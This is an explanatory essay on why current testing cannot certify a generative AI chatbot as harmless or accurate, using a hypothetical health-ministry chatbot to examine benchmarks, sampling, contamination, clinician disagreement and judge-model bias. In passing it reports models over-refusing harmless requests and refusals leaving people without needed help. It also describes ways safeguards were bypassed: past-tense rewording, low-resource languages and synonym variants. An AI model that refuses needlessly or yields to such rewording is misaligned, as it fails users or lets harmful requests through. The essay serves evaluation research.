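# Why no evaluation method yet certifies that a generative AI model is harmless or reliably accurate

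## What a certificate would have to say

Generative AI models are programs that produce open-ended output, such as text, code or images, in reply to a request. An engineer can check both possible outputs of a spam filter, but a generative model can write almost anything, so nobody can list its possible answers in advance. People now ask chatbots, which run on these models, medical, legal and financial questions.

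Developers, outside auditors and a growing number of government institutes test generative AI models heavily before release. An official deciding whether a hospital may use one would like a certificate in which somebody competent states that the model will not hurt people and that its facts are right, and takes responsibility if either claim is wrong. Car makers and drug companies get something close to that for their products. No test result yet justifies such a certificate for a generative model, and the easiest way to see why is to try to write one.

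### How a model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of generative model that writes text, works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The trained model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could follow. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

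Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. With several common kinds of tablet it isn't, because the combination can strain the kidneys. For illustration, suppose the model gives "Check" a 90% probability of being the first word of its answer and "Yes" a 1% probability. Most people who ask will be told to check with a pharmacist, but about one in a hundred will get an answer that starts with "Yes", and every later token will continue a text that has already reassured them.

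Operators can reduce randomness by having the model always choose the most likely token. Its answers to the same question then become more similar, but a reworded question is a new input with new probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, lists inconsistent answers to identical or similar inputs as a weakness of current systems. It also cites work in which adding irrelevant information to maths problems made models markedly worse at solving them.

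Each question q therefore has its own chance of a bad answer, f(q), somewhere between 0 and 1. Questions also differ in how often people ask them. Write w(q) for the share of all traffic that question q makes up, and the failure rate in use is

r = Σ w(q) × f(q),

where the sum runs over every question the public might send. An assessor can get r wrong by misjudging f, for instance by asking each question once and taking the answer as typical. Misjudging w does just as much damage. That happens when the assessor tests on tidy exam questions and the public types half a sentence about a rash.

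### The evidence assessors work with

Much of the published evidence about models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models' scores on the same questions. When no simple rule can score an answer, developers use human rating, in which people grade the output against written criteria. For medical answers, those people should be clinicians. In red teaming, people search for inputs that make a system fail, for example by disguising a forbidden request, and change tactics as they learn what works. Developers commonly publish their results in a system card, which also gives basic details of the model's training and limitations.

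A certificate is a statement by an accountable assessor that a named system meets a stated limit, under stated conditions, with stated confidence. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, but it is not a certificate because it is the developer's own account of what it tried and what happened.

### The five parts

In a hypothetical example, a health ministry runs a public chatbot for health information that gives 10 million answers a month. The ministry asks an assessor for two certificates. Under Certificate A, at most 1 answer in 1 million is seriously harmful. Under Certificate B, at most 1 answer in 100 contains a material false statement, roughly one that could change what the reader does.

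A chatbot that meets both limits may still give ten seriously harmful answers and 100,000 answers containing a material falsehood each month. Whoever sets the limits has to be willing to defend those numbers in public.

Before signing either certificate, the assessor has to specify the system, the conditions of use, the limit, the confidence and the period of validity.

A system includes more than its model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The ministry's chatbot might consist of a model from an outside company, the ministry's standing instructions to it, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a database of patient leaflets. The deployed system also includes the people who use the chatbot. If the ministry replaces the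 filter, its earlier test results describe a system it no longer runs.

Conditions of use include who asks, about what, in which language, and whether they are trying to trick the chatbot. These conditions greatly affect the results. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. They also report that people can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is scarce in its training data, so tests in English are evidence only of how the model behaves in English.

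The limit needs a number and a unit. Both certificates count failures per answer. A limit per user or per month would guarantee something different, since one person may ask forty questions in an evening. Numerical limits are still unusual in this field. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm", without specifying how unlikely. Bengio and colleagues also found that leading developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, typically lack the explicit quantitative thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

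The certificate needs a confidence level because the assessor sees only a sample of answers but must draw a conclusion about all of them. At 95% confidence, the assessor's procedure would pass a chatbot above the limit at most 5 times in 100. A 95% probability that this particular chatbot is within the limit is a stronger claim that needs further assumptions, though people often read the figure that way.

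Then there is the period of validity. Developers go on training models after release and connect them to fresh data, and the public's questions change with the season and the news. So the certificate needs an end date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Filled in, Certificate A might read:

> Release 4 of the ministry's chatbot gives at most 1 seriously harmful answer per million when members of the public type health questions in English for their own use. This claim applies to the chatbot with the instructions, filter and leaflet database in place on 1 March. The confidence level is 95%. This certificate is valid for six months, or until any component changes.

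### Four claims that sound alike

In a meeting about whether to launch, people can go from "we found nothing" to "it's safe" within a few sentences. At least four different claims are involved.

The statement "we saw no failure" covers only answers that somebody has already read, so it can be true of a dangerous system. If a question draws a harmful answer one time in 1,000, an assessor who asks it ten times will almost certainly see no harmful answers. The strength of the evidence also depends on how thoroughly people searched. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, because such teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources.

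Passing a test means reaching a pass mark on a particular set of questions. If the mark is 90%, a system that scores 92% passes despite many visible failures. A pass is also subject to any flaws in the test, such as poor construct validity, which means that the score is weak evidence about what the test claims to measure.

Certificates A and B both state that the system will rarely fail in use. This is a claim about r, the failure rate across the questions the public actually sends. Supporting it with a test result takes two inferences. The first is from the answers somebody read to all the answers the system would give to questions like those in the test, and the second is from the test's questions to the public's. For a limit as low as 1 in 1 million, the first inference alone requires an enormous sample.

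"It cannot fail" means that f(q) is exactly zero for every input the system could receive. No amount of sampling can establish that; it would take a proof about the program. Such a proof is unlikely for a standard language model, because the model gives every token a probability above zero. Unless something rules out the bad continuations, a harmful answer is possible on every question.

The ministry has asked for a bound on the failure rate, which other industries manage to supply. It hasn't asked for a claim that the product cannot fail, so the objection that no product is perfectly safe doesn't address its request.

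### What other certificates leave out

In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier at a set speed with instrumented dummies inside. Buyers can learn a good deal about thousands of other cars from one test, because the factory builds them all to the same design and a collision at that speed follows the same physics every time. The rating does not cover other speeds and angles, or whether the driver will crash. Nobody has found a similarly short set of tests for a chatbot, such as a few dozen questions that can represent everything the public will type.

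Drug trials come closer to what the ministry wants. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, count what happens to each group and report the difference with a margin of uncertainty. The result holds for patients like those in the trial, at the dose they took. A trial with a few thousand participants will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. But the pill on sale next year will contain the same molecule, while a chatbot's supplier may replace the model within months.

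Organisations can already obtain an AI certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI responsibly (IEC, 2023). DQS, which issues these certificates, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, and its first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. ISO (2025) has also published a standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, intended to make them competent and consistent.

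Much of what the ministry's assessor would need therefore already exists, but it is used to assess the organisation. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from ANSI, the American national standards body, says that the standard "does not certify products or services". The certificate announced by Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, likewise covers its management system, including its processes for testing and monitoring. That is useful to know about a supplier, but a company could maintain all of those processes well and still run a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about ibuprofen, at a rate that no auditor has measured.

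### The gap between tests and use

The central difficulty is that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They write that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, which is the kind of assurance Certificate A would be.

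Part of the problem is that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer correctly using shortcuts that would not work on open-ended questions. The test questions may also have been in many models' training data, and most developers neither track nor disclose this, so a high score can reflect memorized answers.

A benchmark score can also be valid for what it measures and still not reflect serious errors. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A health ministry might well ask its supplier for a warm tone, and the benchmark scores would not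 show that the model had become less reliable.

Testers also can't foresee every way to phrase a request. Some models that had learned to refuse a harmful request complied when researchers reworded it in the past tense. It is hard to see how a test designer could have listed every rewording that trivial.

The evidence behind these findings predates December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the evaluation gap has not closed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site from after June 2026, still treats that work as largely undone, although by its count 11 jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes that test models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned more broadly in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* that current safeguards cannot keep pace with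 the growth of AI's capabilities.

For the ministry, the medical results matter most. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. In another study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions researchers posed. That rate is a poor comparison with Certificate A's limit, which is 190,000 times smaller, because "potentially harmful" covers far more than "seriously harmful" and the researchers' questions may not resemble those the ministry's chatbot receives. Nobody can tell how far the chatbot is from its limit until the assessor has settled what counts as serious harm and which questions to ask.

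## Defining harm and error, and choosing the test questions

Before the ministry's assessor can count failures, someone has to define a failure. The two certificates use the terms "seriously harmful" answer and "material false statement". Two clinicians can disagree about whether either term applies to the same answer, even though both terms look clear.

### When an answer is harmful

Suppose someone with a fever asks the chatbot what to do, and it recommends rest and plenty of fluids. That is sound advice for most people, but it could put someone in the hospital if they have heart failure and their doctor has told them to limit how much they drink. So nobody can tell whether the answer is harmful just by reading it.

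Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They put health and finance questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, with and without the user's profile. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") without a profile scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge knew the user was highly vulnerable.

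Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap. This was true both when the researchers chose facts that people said they would be likely to disclose and when they chose the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human raters, so the exact number of points means little, but the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both fields.

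A chatbot designed to decline anything risky as a precaution could still cause harm, because a person who asks about chest pain and gets a refusal may not seek medical help.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm AI systems could cause by leaving things out of medical advice. Its benchmark, NOHARM, is built from 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity, and the scoring penalised missing actions as well as bad ones. Depending on the AI system, the recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems did.

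*IatroBench* (2026), a test of clinical omission with preregistered hypotheses, similarly found that in all six models, harm from what the answers left out exceeded harm from what they contained. However, Anthropic's Opus scored the answers and was also one of the six models tested, and it had the least omission harm.

Some harms result from a series of answers rather than any single one. Suppose someone worried about a mole asks a chatbot about it every night and gets a reasonable, reassuring reply each time. After two months, the person may be more anxious than before and still not have seen a doctor. Both certificates count failures per answer, so this harm would not show up in either.

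Researchers also disagree about which kinds of harm to count. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for scoring medical answers, sorts harm into seven dimensions. It cites another scheme with seven categories, and the two lists share three: psychological harm, economic harm and harm to a person's autonomy. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), divides safety mainly into toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness. None of these headings is bodily injury, which a health ministry would probably put first.

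### When an answer is wrong

Accuracy is harder to test than it seems, because the facts an assessor looks up can go out of date. Doctors used to advise many healthy older people to take a daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Later trials found that for most of them the risk of bleeding outweighed the benefit, and guidelines changed. Training data drawn from decades of web pages includes both the old and the new advice, and an assessor using an outdated answer key would mark the current advice as an error.

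Experts also disagree. In NOHARM, the specialists' ratings fell within two points of one another for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, which is good agreement for medicine. The remaining 4.5% is still more than four times the error rate that Certificate B allows. The two figures count different things, but the comparison shows that honest disagreement could easily exceed so tight a limit.

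True sentences can also mislead. "Most headaches are harmless" is true, but it is a terrible reply to someone whose headache came on within seconds and is the worst of their life, since that can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Someone who checked each sentence of the answer would find nothing false.

The fault there is an omission, and it is hard to limit what counts as one. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes instructions for software that looks for omissions. They define an omission as anything that "medical literature would recommend including" and whose absence may harm the patient, with the harm rated from "none" to "high". The software must also look for the smallest omission that could do even a very low level of harm, and almost any answer short enough for a worried person to read has one.

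### Definitions an assessor could test

The assessor can still write definitions that other people could apply. For Certificate A:

> An answer is seriously harmful if at least two of three clinicians, having read the whole conversation, judge that an adult who acted on it could realistically die, suffer lasting injury or need hospital treatment that a sound answer would have prevented. A refusal or a missing warning counts the same way as bad advice.

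And for Certificate B:

> An answer contains a material false statement if it contradicts the ministry's published guidance on the day of the answer and the error could change what the reader does. Where no guidance exists, at least two of three clinicians must judge the statement false.

These definitions specify who decides, which day's facts count and what to do about refusals. The definition of harm excludes distress, wasted money and anything that builds up over weeks. It also misses harm to the patient who never mentioned heart failure, because the clinicians see only the conversation. The assessor could give the clinicians user profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did, but would then have to find out how many of the chatbot's users fit each profile.

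The definition of falsehood treats the ministry's guidance as the truth, so a chatbot that repeated a mistake in the guidance would pass. It also allows misleading truths and omissions unless they are grave enough to fall under Certificate A. When specialists are evenly divided, the verdict depends on which three clinicians the assessor hired. A ministry that publishes the certificates should publish these definitions next to the numbers, because the definitions require much less than the words "harmless" and "accurate" imply.

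Few ready-made tests separate serious harm from mild harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main measure was a simple proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for their levels. Most of the benchmarks (81%) tested only for known risks.

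### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from questionnaires. A driving theory test, for example, is good evidence that someone knows the road signs but weak evidence that they can drive on ice, so its validity depends on what the score is used to show.

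Psychologists break a test's validity into parts that they can check. The tasks should cover everything important about the trait and resemble the setting in which people will rely on the result. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same trait, and agree less with those from tests of other traits.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well language-model benchmarks meet such standards. They selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered the same set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks it used, how it was scored and what its designers concluded.

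Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has several rival definitions or no clear one. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

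Only 46 of the papers in the review had two independent reviewers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was a middling 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even with these limits, the gap between 16% and good practice still looks large.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to find a way to calculate validity. Psychologists look for groups of test scores that rise and fall together across people, and attribute each group to an underlying ability. When this method is applied to language models, the abilities it finds mostly reflect model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, but their method ignores errors in the scores, such as those caused by mislabelled answers. Kearns combined the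 two methods in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted the data better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method.

This can show whether several benchmarks behave as if they measure a single ability, but not whether that ability is the one a hospital needs. Kearns applied it to tests of capability, where people disagree much less about what counts as "better" than they do for harm.

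### Safety scores that follow something else

Scores on safety tests also partly reflect a model's size and general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score, computed from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely their safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match what people want, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, higher than the 67.5% average between one capability test and another. A developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

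This is partly good news for the ministry, because a more knowledgeable model probably does get fewer doses wrong. But such a score adds little information beyond the model's exam results.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The study found that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently. For tests of refusal, bias and spotting unsafe content, the correlation between two rankings was frequently near zero or negative. Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted the match between their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

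BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows that a test's label can be misleading. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model.

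Desai and colleagues note that disagreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since "bias" or "refusal" may cover several separate things. That seems right, but it doesn't help an assessor decide what a single safety score is evidence of. They also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A chatbot chosen only for its refusal score may therefore give the person with chest pain no useful help.

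Some scores reward a system that makes no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

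F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 real models. Similarly, a health chatbot that ended every reply with "see a doctor" might do well on a test that rewarded indiscriminate warnings.

The same audit compared 18 models on several benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. It may have come first on AgentHarm because a weak model can't finish many tasks of any kind.

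### Whose questions go into the test

Once assessors have defined harm, they can estimate f(q), the chance that the model gives a bad answer to question q. But the model's failure rate in use also depends on w(q), the share of traffic that q makes up.

Suppose that 98% of the chatbot's traffic is routine and draws a bad answer one time in 1,000. The other 2% is about medicine doses for children and draws a bad answer one time in 20. The failure rate in use is then

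0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 500. A test in which half the questions were about children's doses would put it at about 1 in 40. A test with no such questions would put it at 1 in 1,000. The chatbot is the same in all three cases.

If the assessor draws questions at random from real traffic, each kind appears about as often as people ask it, so the test's failure rate is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use. When the dangerous questions are rare, the assessor can collect more of them and then weight the results to match real traffic. In the example, that means testing 1,000 questions of each kind and weighting the two failure rates 98 to 2.

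Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is to hand, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of the method in another 27.0%. Exam papers are a popular source, but their questions have hidden features. For example, examiners setting a maths exam without calculators pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can do sums with awkward numbers.

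A chatbot that hasn't launched has no real user messages to test it on. The ministry could borrow questions from its telephone line, but people speak to a nurse differently from how they type to a machine, and health questions are private. Substitutes for real messages can also mislead badly. Liu and colleagues report that software trained on older datasets to detect harmful text performed poorly on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots. Most earlier work had relied on text from social media.

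When an assessor has only a benchmark, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests about self-harm (97.8%) and requests for hateful content (95.1%). After this correction, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, so it corrects only w, and f still comes from the benchmark.

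### Questions the model has already seen

A test is contaminated when its questions have leaked into a model's training data. One way to detect this is to write a new test of the same style and difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some leading models scored about the same on both tests, but others, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored noticeably lower on the new one. So contamination inflates some models' scores and not others', which can rank the models in the wrong order.

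Other detection methods look for signs that a model was trained on the exact wording of a test. They work less well when the training data contained a paraphrase. The most direct check is to search the training data, but outsiders cannot do this when the developer keeps the data secret. Even a clean result can become outdated, because the next round of training may include the test.

Keeping some questions secret is a better defence, and Wu and colleagues show how to check that it works. They published only part of NOHARM, then had two models memorise that part. Both models scored nearly perfectly on the public questions but not on the private ones, so this kind of cheating would be easy to spot. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

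### When every model gets full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the highest result achieved that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divided it by the error one would expect in that gap from chance. Calling the result R, their saturation index is

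S = exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7, which means that the gap was less than about 0.6 of its expected error. Saturation can come quickly: of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% had already reached that level, against 54.5% of those more than five years old.

The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. When they used the real number instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band of the index. The finding that secret test sets saturate just as much as public ones is also uncertain, because it rests on only four secret sets. The link between larger test sets and less saturation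 is better supported.

Saturation makes it harder to rank models, but it matters differently for a certificate, since the ministry has asked whether its chatbot is within a limit, regardless of whether every rival is too. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. But a model that gets everything right on a test of a few hundred questions may still fail one time in 1,000, and near the top of the scale a good part of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

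### Changing the wording

Even a secret, well-sampled question presents a problem in only one way, and a model's accuracy can change when the presentation does. Ulurmak and Kurban cite work in which changing only the layout of the prompt moved the accuracy of an older model, Llama 2 13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are less sensitive to such changes, but they are still affected. NOHARM includes 1,000 variants in which physicians changed details of a case without changing what a doctor ought to do, and every model did worse on them.

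Moshood, Bolante and colleagues applied the idea to developers' own safety claims in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026). They found 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by prompting the model. SORRY-Bench, a well-known set of harmful requests, had a relevant prompt for just 17 of those 29.

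They then sent both models 97 prompts from the set. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers also had software generate 1,836 variations, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym or adding "quietly" to a request for ways to screen out job applicants by gender. Automated scoring flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original appeared to comply with a variation. Three people read those cases and confirmed 19. In most of the others, either the new wording had lost the harmful intent or the model hadn't actually complied.

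Those 19 cases came from about 3,400 answers to variations of prompts that the models had refused, or roughly 1 in 180. That is rare, and the prompts were harmful requests, which are nothing like a health chatbot's ordinary traffic. Even so, the 19 cases contradicted six of the nine developer claims that the benchmark could test. Those were the claims for which it had a relevant prompt and a switch from refusing to complying would count as evidence against them. A claim that a model refuses something is easy to contradict, because one wording that gets the model to comply is enough. The 293 flagged cases that people did not confirm show that a careless test can make a system look much worse than it is.

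### The case for better benchmarks

Benchmarks can still be useful, because most of these faults have known remedies. Bean and colleagues end with a checklist: define what is being measured, sample tasks that represent it, keep some questions private, report uncertainty and study the errors. NOHARM follows much of it. It uses real cases and an established severity scale, counts omissions, includes reworded variants and keeps a private set. It also found, usefully for buyers, that clinical tools that look up medical sources made fewer harmful errors than general-purpose models.

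The remedies have drawbacks. Fresh questions reduce contamination but make this year's score hard to compare with last year's, so Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable core of questions with a hidden set that changes. Realistic questions are also specific to a setting. NOHARM's cases are notes that doctors wrote to specialists at an academic medical centre, whereas a member of the public supplies far less information.

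So the ministry would do best to build its own test. It could run a limited trial, sample the participants' questions, add extra questions on dangerous topics and weight them properly, word each question in several ways, and replace some of the questions every few months. Such a test would catch common failures and could quickly show that the chatbot doesn't qualify for a certificate. If 30 of the first 1,000 randomly sampled answers contained a material false statement, the chatbot would almost certainly be over Certificate B's limit of 1 in 100.

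## Scoring open-ended answers

After choosing good questions, assessors have to decide which of the chatbot's answers are failures. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam because each question has one right letter, but the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets has hundreds of good answers. One might name the tablets that cause trouble, while another might suggest paracetamol or ask which tablet the person takes. No answer key can list them all, so assessors match words, ask experts, check answers against a written rubric, or have another language model judge them.

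### Matching words

The simplest method compares each answer with a reference answer written in advance. Exact match gives a point only if the two are identical, so it works for very short answers such as "Paris" but few others. A looser method applies the F1 formula to words. Precision is then the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used both methods to mark short factual answers, with an F1 of 0.5 enough to pass under the looser one.

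That rule would be dangerous for health advice. Suppose the reference answer for a question about ramipril, a common blood pressure drug, is "You shouldn't take ibuprofen with ramipril", and the chatbot writes "You can take ibuprofen with ramipril". Five of the six words match, so F1 is 0.83 and the answer passes.

### Asking clinicians

The definitions in the ministry's certificates rely on panels of three clinicians, which is expensive. If each clinician needs two minutes per answer, a panel needs a combined 10,000 hours to read 100,000 answers, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

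Clinicians also disagree when they score answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would barely help, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the rest came from the case or from chance.

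Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled. Fuller case notes might therefore make a panel somewhat more consistent, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and members of the public will still leave details out of their questions.

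Even a single expert can be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For a borderline type of abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

People agree more when the question is narrower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests. The researchers checked 90 batches of work from hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not labels. The labellers were deciding whether the model had gone along with the request, whether or not its instructions would have worked. That is much easier than deciding whether medical advice could put someone in hospital.

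### Rubrics, and how HealthBench uses them

A rubric is a checklist that breaks one large judgement into smaller ones. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians and released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might add ten points for telling the person to call an ambulance and subtract eight for suggesting an antacid and rest. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, without seeing the points, and software calculates the score.

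This makes it much easier to see why an answer lost points. But a total score is not a failure rate, because points for clarity and thoroughness can offset those lost for a dangerous sentence. An assessor working on Certificate A would have to pick out the criteria that describe serious harm and count them separately.

Physicians wrote the rubrics, but a judge model does the routine grading. OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 criteria. The grader scored 0.709 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. Percentage agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

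The grader does about as well as another physician would, which is a good reason to use it to compare average scores but a weaker reason to base a certificate on it. Some of the physicians' errors are random and cancel out over many answers, while a model can make the same mistake in the same direction every time. In another medical comparison, a panel of judge models was slightly more consistent (0.47) than clinicians were with one another (0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas think this probably reflects steadiness rather than better judgement.

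Rubrics also help with safety questions. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of 3,489 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Each rubric listed the specific harms to look for and exemptions such as common-sense information. On 236 answers that people had labelled, a judge model agreed with the people 95.3% of the time when using these rubrics and 87.3% of the time when using general safety instructions. That is a large gain, and no expert had to write the rubrics, but the sample is small.

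### What sways a judge model

An assessor gives a judge model the question, the answer and instructions, and the model returns a verdict. It might choose the better of two answers, score one answer on a scale, or work through a rubric. This costs far less than a panel of clinicians, but features unrelated to quality can affect the verdict.

One source of bias in model judges is the order of the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so these models were partly choosing by position. The effect depends on the judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that three judges chose the first answer 61% to 66% of the time, while *Reliability without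 Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, found very little order bias in three Anthropic models. An assessor can avoid the problem by having the judge read one answer at a time.

Model judges tend to favour longer answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question with their authorship hidden. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since NOHARM found that omissions cause most of the severe errors. But *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* looked at pairs that the judges had scored almost equally, and the longer answer still won between 55% and 81% of the time.

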